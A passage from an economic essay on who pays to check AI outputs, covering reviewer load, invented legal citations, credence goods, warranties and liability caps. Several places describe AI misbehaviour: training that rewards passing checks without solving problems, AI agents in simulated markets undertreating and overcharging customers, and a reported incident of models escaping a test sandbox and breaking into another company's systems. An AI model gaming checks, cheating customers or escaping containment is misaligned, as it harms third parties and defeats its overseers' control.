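Competition can also make firms wait too long to release. In the model, when testing is imprecise and the risk is fairly high, a firm may hold back and let its rival's customers discover the faults. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors always release too early, but it assumes that later entrants gain little. The incentive to wait therefore depends largely on how profitable it is to release second, and a developer that can still sell to most customers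 six months later has good reason to wait.

### Checks that make models better

Developers spend heavily on checking when it improves the model. In one common training method, a model tries many times to solve a math problem or write a program. Software checks each attempt by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running the code, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Once somebody has written the check, a computer can repeat it at little cost, and the developer gets a more capable model to sell.

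But this works only for things software can judge. A check that gives one point for success and none for anything else also encourages guessing, as benchmarks do. If the check misses part of what people want, training can strengthen behavior that passes without solving the problem, like the score-chasing in Pinter's model.

Mathematics is the clearest case of ample checking. People or AI models can write a proof in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify.

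By November 2026 the same task took much less time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a figure of 30 hours. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 AI agents reproduced the proof.

The company Axiom Math worked on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had published the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 noteworthy problems that had to be resolved. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton,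 Ilin and colleagues, describes resolving one of these problems by taking a different route around a flawed argument.

Nobody could read 43 million lines to find the agents' mistakes, so the proof would have little value without Lean's automatic check. Lean also rejects faulty steps during the work, before anyone relies on them. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the final theorem mean what mathematicians intend, but that is far less to read than the whole proof.

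Developers sometimes pay for slower tests too, when the results can improve or demonstrate what AI can do. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announces a protein design competition, run with the testing company Adaptyv, that offers up to $1 million in Claude credits and laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. At the price mentioned earlier, about $100 per design, the tests would cost around half a million dollars.

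### How much developers spend

Gan's model assumes, for an illustrative scenario, that a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Capability research would then get ten times as much computing power as safety research. These shares do not come from any developer's accounts, and they leave out salaries and payments to outside testers. Gan also defines safety research as work that makes AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, which covers only part of what a developer might do to catch ordinary errors.

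Real accounts could be misleading too, because the same activity can belong under several headings. A developer might record the computing used to check answers during training as capability research, and the extra reasoning that makes a model more consistent as a cost of serving customers. Two developers that did the same checking could then report very different spending on it.

Even an accurate ratio would not show whether developers spend too little, because that depends on how much harm the next dollar of checking would prevent.

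## Errors that other people pay for

The errors a developer leaves in a model pass to its users, who catch some of them. The rest reach somebody else, such as a colleague or a court. Fewer errors get that far when users and their employers check more.

### How much people check

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completes within a year. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

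| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Failures did not visibly rise. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company may have been paying for reviews that caught little, in which case it was right to drop them, or the faults may take longer to show. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The figures also cover reviews, not tests, and reading a program is a weaker check than running it.

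Across the wider software industry, output has grown much less than the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. Adopting the full range of AI coding tools led developers to save 180% more changes and work on 50% more projects, but publish only 30% more releases, meaning finished versions for people to use. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still need people, such as review.

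If developers released whatever the models wrote, releases should have risen more closely in line with code. The gap suggests that people still hold work back to check it, but the evidence is weak because one release can contain more changes than before. At the company He and colleagues studied, 85% of changes were still getting through at the end, down only slightly from 91%.

Outside software, the best figures come from worker surveys. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, covering ten common tasks. Respondents said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%.

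They may still have checked some of that two-thirds, since a paralegal who looks up all twenty citations in a memo and finds them correct has nothing to edit. If nine in ten of an AI's outputs are right, even a perfect checker will leave those nine unchanged. Editing doesn't prove that somebody checked, either, because a manager can rewrite a report for tone without looking up any of its numbers. Epoch AI itself cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. Only 6% of outputs went through unchanged, so most workers at least read what they were passing on.

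### Whether money makes people more careful

An experiment with planted errors can show how many wrong answers people let through, while a survey can't because nobody knows which answers were wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Half the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which other sites the participants visited.

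Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Their prior trust in chatbots explained this difference better than any feature of the answers. When people decide whether to check by habit instead of risk, they will spend effort on correct answers and miss some wrong ones.

These participants earned a flat fee per question, so a wrong answer cost them nothing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, added a financial stake. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, because the AI model they used almost always got these wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and could say "I don't know" for free.

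Among people who could ask the AI, the stake raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. Those with a stake asked for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. But people who had no AI did better than both groups, with 28% correct without a stake and 33% with one. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked for the answers elsewhere, so the improvement with a stake may have come from people trusting their own memories more, without any extra checking.

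Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, found a larger effect when they combined money with feedback. They gave 450 people logic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, along with an AI assistant that sometimes confidently recommended it. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. When people in this group consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They still accepted most of the bad advice, but they also followed good advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious. Because the group received both pay and feedback, the study can't show how much of the gain came from the money. Workers also seldom learn within seconds that an answer was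 wrong.

Paying people for accuracy does not always help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which a bonus did not significantly reduce over-reliance on an AI assistant. Among people working without the assistant, the bonus raised the share of hard cases they got right from 61% to 67%.

How an employer pays may matter as much as how much. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, point out that paying only for correct answers still leaves a reason to accept the AI's answer, since accepting takes no effort. In their model, a worker accepts it whenever

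P(AI right) ≥ P(worker right) − effort ÷ stakes

The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a worker gains $1 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Solving the problem alone takes effort worth 20 cents, and the worker would be right 80% of the time. The worker will accept the AI's answer even if the AI is right only 70% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tested three ways of paying 180 people to identify objects in distorted pictures, each with the same maximum earnings. Compared with paying only for correct answers, a bonus for solving a picture independently reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved results when it was offered only where the AI was unsure. When a smaller bonus was offered on every picture, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy, because they also collected it on pictures where they should have trusted the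 AI.

In the experiments that paid for accuracy, people who followed bad advice lost their own money. At work, someone else often bears the loss, so people have less reason to check the advice.

### Four groups who receive the errors

An unchecked output usually reaches a colleague first. Suppose a programmer could find a fault in an AI-written change in 10 minutes, but a reviewer would need 30 because they have to work out what the change is for. If the programmer skips the check, they save 10 minutes and the reviewer spends 30 finding the fault.

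He and colleagues found signs of this burden, though they did not measure reviewers' hours. Among changes by the same developer, in the same month and of similar size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that the extra maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

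A reviewer with no time to read a change properly can approve it anyway, and any fault in it then becomes a problem for the company's customers. At the company in the study, the number of changes the typical reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled after the surge, while the number they commented on stayed at about three a month.

In court, the people who receive a filing with AI errors work for someone other than the side that submitted it. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Damien Charlotin's list of decisions about AI-invented material had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases were falling, from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and does not consider invented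 citations a major problem.

Charlotin includes only judicial decisions, not every filing with a false citation, so the count leaves out errors that no court noticed. A decision may also come long after the filing, so the latest fall could partly reflect delay. But a few hundred cases a quarter, from dozens of countries, is small compared with the number of documents that lawyers and litigants file.

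The exchange is still lopsided for the people involved. A filer who doesn't look up twenty citations saves a few minutes if checking means confirming that the cases exist, or some hours if it means reading them. The opposing lawyer then has to search for a case that doesn't exist, which takes longer than finding a real one because a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. If the lawyer complains, a clerk or judge has to search again.

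In a ruling quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warned that errors in such briefs waste the opponent's and the court's time and money. She added that the errors may damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote. Those judges may have no connection with the case.

Volunteers who maintain free software have even less connection with the people who send them errors. The program curl transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars and many other devices. A small team looks after its security, and for years the project paid rewards to anyone who reported a real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about one in twenty described a real flaw. Each report occupied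 three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, so a false report that took minutes to generate took up 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's work.

The reward encouraged this the way benchmarks encourage models to guess, because the project paid for correct reports and didn't penalize wrong ones. If a report costs $1 to generate and a real flaw earns $1,000, sending it is profitable on average whenever the chance of being right is above one in a thousand. The project ended the rewards in January 2026, which removed the incentive to guess but also meant that honest researchers lost their pay. Better models should make more of these reports worth reading, but the team has to investigate each one to find out which.

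Journal referees face a similar problem, and they are usually unpaid. Suppose an author saves five hours by not checking the references and calculations in an AI-written paper, and the journal sends it to three referees. They spend twelve hours between them, four each, discovering that it is unsound. If the author then submits the same paper to a second journal, new referees will probably have to repeat that work, because journals don't usually share their reports. The author may even benefit from the first review, since one of the referees has listed the errors to fix.

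### Why partial responsibility is not enough

The senders in these cases save time and bear little of the harm they cause others. Catalini and colleagues see this as the main market failure in AI, because firms keep the gains from using unverified work while other people bear part of the risk. As in the earlier worked example, a firm that bears only part of the harm tends to stop checking too soon.

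The shortfall may be small, though. In that example, a firm that bears 20% of the harm leaves an avoidable cost of $239,000 a year. If it bore 90%, it would spend about $289,000 on checking instead of the ideal $299,600, and the avoidable cost would be less than $600. When a check is all or nothing, there may be no shortfall. If a $20 check prevents $100 of expected harm, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm will still buy it.

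A sender's incentive to check an AI output depends on whether they bear nearly all of the loss from an error or almost none of it. Employers and customers can increase the sender's share by punishing carelessness, and many economists would expect them to.

Employers are well placed to stop senders from shifting work to receivers when they employ both. If a programmer saves 10 minutes by making a reviewer spend 30 more, the company loses 20 minutes, so it has good reason to stop the practice if it notices. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official target was the number of completed changes per engineer, which counted a programmer's extra changes but not the reviewer's time. An employer can fix this by measuring both, without outside help.

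Customers can punish a careless supplier by leaving. This gives the supplier a reason to check its work if the business it expects to lose is worth more than the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer saves $300 by not checking a brief, and there is a 3% chance that a client will discover an error and leave. Checking makes financial sense if that client's future business is worth more than $10,000, as it often is. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers caught with invented citations lose their credibility, though some still win because they were right about the rest of the case.

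Many senders have no such business to lose. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions on Charlotin's list involve people representing themselves. They have no clients and may never appear in court again. They have a strong interest in winning their case, but they may not know how to check a citation, and many use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. Similarly, someone who sends a false bug report can open a new account, and an author can submit to another journal.

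Customers also punish only the harm they notice and care about. A client may leave a lawyer who loses a case through carelessness, but not one who wins after wasting the other side's time. Reputation therefore works best when the harm falls on the paying customer, as when a company's software crashes. It does little to protect opponents, volunteers and referees, who can't take their business elsewhere. Charlotin attributes the fall in court cases to better models, which could produce it without anyone checking more, so the fall doesn't show that punishment is working.

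### When one check could serve everyone

Even a firm that paid for all the harm from its own errors might check too little, because its checks can also help others. If one firm tests how well a model handles a new tax rule, every firm that uses the model for tax work could use the result, but the firm that pays for the test has no reason to count their gain. Catalini and colleagues therefore describe verification tools and reliable records of what is true as public goods.

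Suppose 50 accounting firms use the same model but don't share the costs or results of testing it, and a proper test of the tax rule costs $20,000. If the result would save each firm $5,000, no firm will pay for the test, although together they would save $250,000. If it would save each firm $40,000, all 50 will run the test, spending $1 million to learn what one of them could have found out for $20,000.

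Publishing the results prevents the repetition but gives each firm a reason to wait for another to go first. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n firms decide separately whether to run a test that costs c, and each gains b if anyone runs it. If they all behave alike, each will be undecided between testing and waiting when the cost equals the gain multiplied by the chance that nobody else tests:

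c = b × q^(n − 1)

Here q is the chance that any one firm waits. If the test costs $20,000 and is worth $40,000 to each firm, two firms will each test half of the time, and there is a 25% chance that neither does. With ten firms, each tests only about 7% of the time, and the chance that nobody tests rises to 46%, even though the test would now be worth $400,000 to the group. There is also a 17% chance that two or more firms pay for the same test.

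Real firms can talk to each other and split the cost of a check, which this calculation rules out. They may also profit from keeping the results private. Catalini and colleagues advise companies to build up their own stores of verified data, because rivals can't easily copy them. That gives a firm a reason to check more, but its rivals then have to repeat the work.

The benefit of sharing a check's results also depends on what was checked. Looking up the citations in one legal brief helps only the few people who will read it, but the filer could still save them time by sharing the results.

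Sharing the result of a check saves work only if the next person trusts it. If a lawyer states that they have verified every citation in a filing, the opposing lawyer still has to look up the citations, because a careless lawyer could have made the same statement.

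## Why avoided failures are hard to sell

Clients who can't tell whether a lawyer checked the citations have no reason to pay extra for checking, so careful lawyers lose out. Sellers of AI services have the same problem, because customers can compare price, speed and how well the answers read, but often can't compare accuracy. Customers also don't see the errors that checks prevent.

### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

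*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can drive good products off the market. Owners know whether their car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars decide not to sell either.

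In Akerlof's model, this continues until nobody trades. Owners value a car at its quality, which ranges from 0 to 2, and buyers value it at 1.5 times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 to buyers on average, which is less than the price. Raising the price to attract better cars doesn't help, because the average car on offer is still worth only three-quarters of its price to buyers.

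Suppose two AI services look alike to customers. Each customer uses 1,000 answers a month, which would be worth $1,000 if they were all correct, and loses $10 for each wrong one.

| Per customer, per month | 99% accurate service | 95% accurate service |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 50 |
| Value to the customer | $900 | $500 |
| Cost of providing it | $750 | $400 |
| Gain to customer and seller together | $150 | $100 |

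If customers could see the difference, they would buy the more accurate service. If they can't, and the services on sale are split evenly between the two kinds, they will pay at most $700, the average value. The more accurate service costs $750 to provide, so its seller leaves the market. Customers are left with the 95% service, and the extra $50 of gain is lost.

The more accurate service can survive if over 62.5% of the services on sale are like it, because the average value then exceeds $750. But any one seller could save $350 per customer by checking less, and customers would still pay the same price. Akerlof's explanation is that the reward for good quality goes mainly to the group of sellers rather than to the one that provides it.

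Some customers can avoid this problem by testing the services themselves. If a customer checks 100 answers from each, the more accurate service will show fewer errors about 94% of the time. At $20 each, the 200 checks cost $4,000. If competition keeps prices close to cost, the customer in the table gains only $50 a month by picking the better service, so the test would take 80 months to pay for itself. A company that uses 100 times as many answers would recover the money in less than a month. Hidden accuracy is therefore mostly a problem for small customers who can't find out which service the large ones chose.

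### When using a product doesn't reveal its quality

Someone who acts on a wrong tax answer may never find out it was wrong, which makes the answer a credence good. Car buyers, by contrast, discover a lemon after driving it for a while. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, credit Darby and Karni with adding credence goods in 1973 to an older list that included goods people can judge before buying and goods they can judge by using them.

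Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe three ways for an expert to cheat a customer who doesn't know what they need. A mechanic can do too little work to fix the car, do more than it needs, or charge for work they didn't do. An AI service could likewise run a cheap model on a hard question, run an expensive model on an easy one, or bill for the expensive model while running the cheap one.

In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the idea that surgeons sell unnecessary operations to people who can't judge the advice, although doctors' families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

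A mechanic's customers at least know whether the car runs. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) contrasts this with products whose benefit the buyer never observes, such as tuna from dolphin-friendly fishing. AI outputs include both kinds. Users can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but they may never notice a mistake in the summary of a long report.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep experts honest under certain conditions. Customers must be alike, and it must be too costly for them to take a diagnosis to another expert for treatment. Customers must also be able to verify which treatment they received, or the expert must be liable for fixing the problem.

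### Markets with AI on both sides

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested how much verification and liability matter when AI models act as experts and customers. In each simulated market, four experts competed for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and earned 10 units if the expert solved it. A thorough treatment cost the expert 6 units and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. The experts set a price for each treatment. After seeing the prices, each customer either chose an expert or stayed out and received 1.6 units.

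Erlei compared three sets of rules, and also ran the experiment with people in both roles:

| Rule | What the expert must do | AI customers who hired an AI expert | Human customers who hired a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 66% |
| Verifiability | Charge for the treatment actually given | 0% | 66% |
| Liability | Solve the customer's problem | 100% | 78% |

With no rule, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. A customer who expects this has a 50% chance of earning 10, so hiring the expert is worth an average of 5 minus the price. Prices were whole numbers, so such a customer would pay at most 3. The AI experts asked for more than 3, and no AI customer hired one.

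Most AI experts set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable than the thorough one, although verifiability should have led them to prices that gave them no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one, for example, would have earned an expert 1 unit either way. When told to maximize the combined earnings of experts and customers, the experts chose treatments honestly, but customers couldn't see that instruction and still stayed away.

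The AI in these markets was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and the collapse was no longer complete. Almost every customer hired experts instructed to maximize combined earnings, because those experts charged so little that they lost money. Under verifiability, customers also hired experts who had no stated goal and planned to cheat them. The total collapse without liability was therefore partly due to the older model's behavior, but with both models every customer bought when experts were liable.

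Liability was also perfect in these experiments, since the software didn't let an expert leave a problem unsolved. Real customers have to prove a failure and collect compensation.

With no rule to protect them, human customers were warier of AI experts than of human ones, and only 44% to 50% hired an AI expert. With liability, they hired AI and human experts at about the same rate. In another experiment, Erlei let human experts hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Without a rule, 80% of customers hired someone when they could see which goal each expert had chosen, compared with 66% when the goals were hidden. These customers could rely on the information because it came from the experimenter, whereas a real seller could state one goal and give its AI another.

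### No credit for prevention

Even an honest seller has trouble pointing to the errors it prevented. A customer of the 99% accurate service may notice some of its ten errors a month, but never sees the 40 others that the 95% service would have made.

The same thing happens inside firms. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of attempts to improve how companies work, in industries from semiconductors to oil. Most of the organizations rewarded people who rescued troubled projects more than people who prevented the trouble. The rescuers won promotion and then tended to favor people like themselves.

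Delay makes the problem worse. When workers skip maintenance or training, output rises at once, but the damage appears months or years later. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers demand more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours of work a week from each person. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipping improvement work. The managers can't see where the hours came from, so they attribute all six to extra effort, three times the true amount, and apply more pressure next time. A manager who asks for more AI-written reports could make the same mistake if staff meet the target by checking less.

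Case studies can't show how common this is, but *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found a similar pattern in election results from more than 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but on average they did not respond to spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an average dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

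They suggest three reasons why voters reward relief more than preparedness. Voters can't observe how bad a flood would have been without the new defenses, and the benefit may arrive after the president has left office. Relief also goes mostly to individuals as direct payments, while preparedness protects everyone in an area. This last reason has little to do with visibility, so the voting results don't measure how much credit prevention loses because voters can't see its benefits.

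Companies can do more than voters to make prevention visible. A firm that logs every error its checkers catch can show what they saved, and a buyer can run two AI services side by side and count the mistakes. But both methods require someone to check outputs against reality, which is the expense buyers were hoping to avoid.

### Reputation

Akerlof expected markets to develop remedies for hidden quality, including brand names and guarantees. But a brand, like a lawyer's reputation, protects customers only from errors they notice.

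Suppose customers notice one error in ten. A customer of the 99% service then sees about one error a month, and a customer of the 95% service sees about five. Either customer may think this is normal for AI unless they can compare experiences with other people, which ratings allow them to do. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer and colleagues in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers, while the chance to diagnose their own problem did not.

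Reputation reduced cheating only slightly in a laboratory market that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with human players over 16 rounds. Experts undertreated 73% of customers with big problems when customers couldn't recognize individual experts from round to round, and 64% when they could, according to Erlei and Meub, who compare the experiment with their own simulations.

With GPT-5.1 in both roles, the effect of letting customers recognize experts depended on the experts' instructions. When experts had no stated goal, it reduced undertreatment from almost 100% to 87%, and customers earned more. Experts instructed to maximize their own earnings kept cheating everyone, and customers earned about half what they would have made by staying out. The AI customers kept returning because prices were low. They learned their earnings after every round, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain why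 they failed to punish cheats. Customers of real AI services often don't get even that feedback.

A seller that depends on its reputation also has the most reason to fix the errors that are easiest to spot. It might stop its model from inventing legal cases, which a simple search would expose, but not from misreading real ones.

### Published error rates

If sellers can prove how accurate they are, buyers may be able to judge even those that publish nothing. Suppose three services are 99%, 97% and 95% accurate, and buyers assume that any service that publishes nothing is average. The best one publishes its figure to stand out. Buyers then expect 96% from the other two, so the 97% service publishes as well, and buyers can tell that the silent one is the worst. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's argument.

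The principle fails if customers don't understand the figures. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model two AI firms that choose between a basic service and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run. The reliable firm can buy an honest certificate, but only some customers know what it means, while everyone notices the slower speed. On average, customers see the reliable service's advantage as:

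λv − ℓ

Here λ is the share of customers who understand the certificate, v is the value of the extra reliability, and ℓ is the cost of the slower speed. If v is $40, ℓ is $10, and only 20% of customers understand the certificate, the reliable service looks $2 worse than the basic one. Its actual benefit is $25, even after subtracting an extra $5 in running costs. A firm that switched to it would earn more from sales only if over 37.5% of customers understood the certificate, and it would still have to recover the cost of building and certifying the service. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, in which both firms offer the basic service even though people would be better off if one offered the reliable service.

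Even when customers understand an advertised error rate, it may be inaccurate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarizes patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation concluded that its accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

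Hospitals could hardly have tested that claim themselves. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no such error. At $20 a check, that would cost $6 million.

The same month, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, acted against DoNotPay, a company that sold "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Penalties of this size may not deter a large seller. Honest sellers also suffer when customers learn to distrust every accuracy claim.

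### When a warranty is believable

A seller can also promise to pay for its mistakes, and the promise costs more for a seller that makes more of them. Suppose both services in the earlier example pay customers $10 for every wrong answer. The payments raise the 99% service's total cost from $750 to $850 a month, and the 95% service's from $400 to $900. Customers now lose nothing from errors, so they choose the cheaper service, which can be the more accurate one even if nobody measures its accuracy.

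But customers have to prove the errors. If they can prove only one in ten, the warranty costs the two sellers $10 and $50 a month. The seller of the 95% service can then offer the same warranty and still charge about $300 less. In this example, the warranty favors the more accurate seller only if customers can prove more than 87.5% of the errors.

A larger payment can make up for missing proof. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, calculates that full compensation requires a payment of at least

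v ÷ θ

where v is the customer's loss and θ is the chance of proving a failure that has happened. If customers lose $10 per error and can prove one in ten, the seller must promise $100 for each proven error. The warranty then costs the two sellers $100 and $500 a month again, and distinguishes them as before.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, points out two limits on such promises. First, the seller has to be able to pay, which is harder when losses are large and has become harder since insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026. Second, courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the real loss. Bauer puts the usual limit at about the size of the loss in the United States and around three times the loss in England. To get full compensation, customers must be able to prove nearly every failure under the American limit and at least a third of failures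 under the English one. Bauer based these multiples on legal rules and cases, not data on AI contracts.

Customers who check for errors with the same AI model the seller uses will have even less proof, because they will tend to miss the model's errors. Bauer also assumes that customers can do nothing to prevent a failure. But a lawyer can look up a citation before filing it, and a full warranty would give the lawyer less reason to. Sellers may therefore want customers to bear part of the loss, but a partial warranty is a weaker signal.

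Customers learn little about quality from a warranty that costs good and bad sellers nearly the same amount. If the contract in the example caps payments at $100 a month, the warranty costs the 99% service about $88 and the 95% service $100, even if customers can prove every error. That $12 difference is far less than the $350 the worse service saves by being less accurate. Customers get some insurance, and the seller adds its cost to the price. Similarly, a promise to cover copyright claims protects the customer from a lawsuit but is not evidence that the model's answers are true.

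Warranties are most useful for failures that a customer can't foresee but can easily prove afterwards. If a program crashes, the customer's records show when it happened, and a seller whose programs rarely crash can afford to promise more. But a customer who never learns that the answer to a tax question was wrong won't make a claim, however generous the warranty.

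## Where liability and insurance fall short

A customer without a useful warranty can still sue, and so can a third party. If whoever chooses the amount of checking had to pay for all the harm from missed errors, the amount that was best for them would also be best for society. In the earlier worked example, a firm that also had to pay the $4,000 that each error costs other people would raise its yearly spending on checks from $138,600 to $299,600, without anyone having to tell it how to check.

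Courts may make the firm pay far less than the full harm. Suppose one victim in ten sues, half of those win, and winners recover 80% of their loss. The firm then pays other people an average of $160 per error, or 4% of the harm, and raises its spending only to about $153,500. The other 96% is a liability gap, the harm that in practice no court will make anyone pay for.

Even if a firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would still have no reason to count the benefit other firms get from its checks. Liability has the same limit for AI safety research, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI.

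### Contracts that cap the damages

AI developers' contracts pass most losses on to customers. Under OpenAI's business contract, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes another clause that limits OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a wrong answer could recover at most 2% of its loss. Other leading developers offer comparable terms.

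OpenAI caps its liability to consumers at what they paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater, according to a copy of the terms kept by the archive ConductAtlas. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover up to $240. The terms also rule out any payment for lost profits or data, to the extent the law allows.

Such caps may make sense between businesses. A developer can't tell whether a customer will use an answer in a poem or a drug prescription, while the customer knows what is at stake and may be able to check more cheaply. If the customer pays for any harm to its own clients, shifting the loss from the developer to the customer may do little damage. But CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are few developers to choose from. Small companies may also be unable to pay for the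 harm.

Developers do accept liability for copyright claims. In its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI promises to protect business customers who build on its models if someone claims that an output infringes intellectual property, with some exceptions. According to CSIS, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make similar promises, but these don't cover injury, defamation or discrimination.

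Sellers of physical goods used similar disclaimers until American courts stopped enforcing them in the mid-20th century. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software companies can still rely on theirs.

A contractual liability cap doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, but they also have no contract to enforce. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defenses. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

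### Proving fault and cause

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant took too little care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be to prove fault. In 2023, ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that a reasonable company would have taken more care. The court also counted ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes in OpenAI's favor, even though Walters had never agreed to its terms.

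Walters had a weak case for other reasons. The journalist soon realized the accusation was false and never published it, and Walters did not claim to have lost money. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people believe an AI's false statement and act on it. CSIS mentions a $110 million defamation claim against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

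Causation is also hard to prove. If a doctor consults an AI and then harms a patient, the patient has to show that the AI's answer changed the treatment. The doctor may not have kept the answer, and the developer holds the records that would show how the model produced it.

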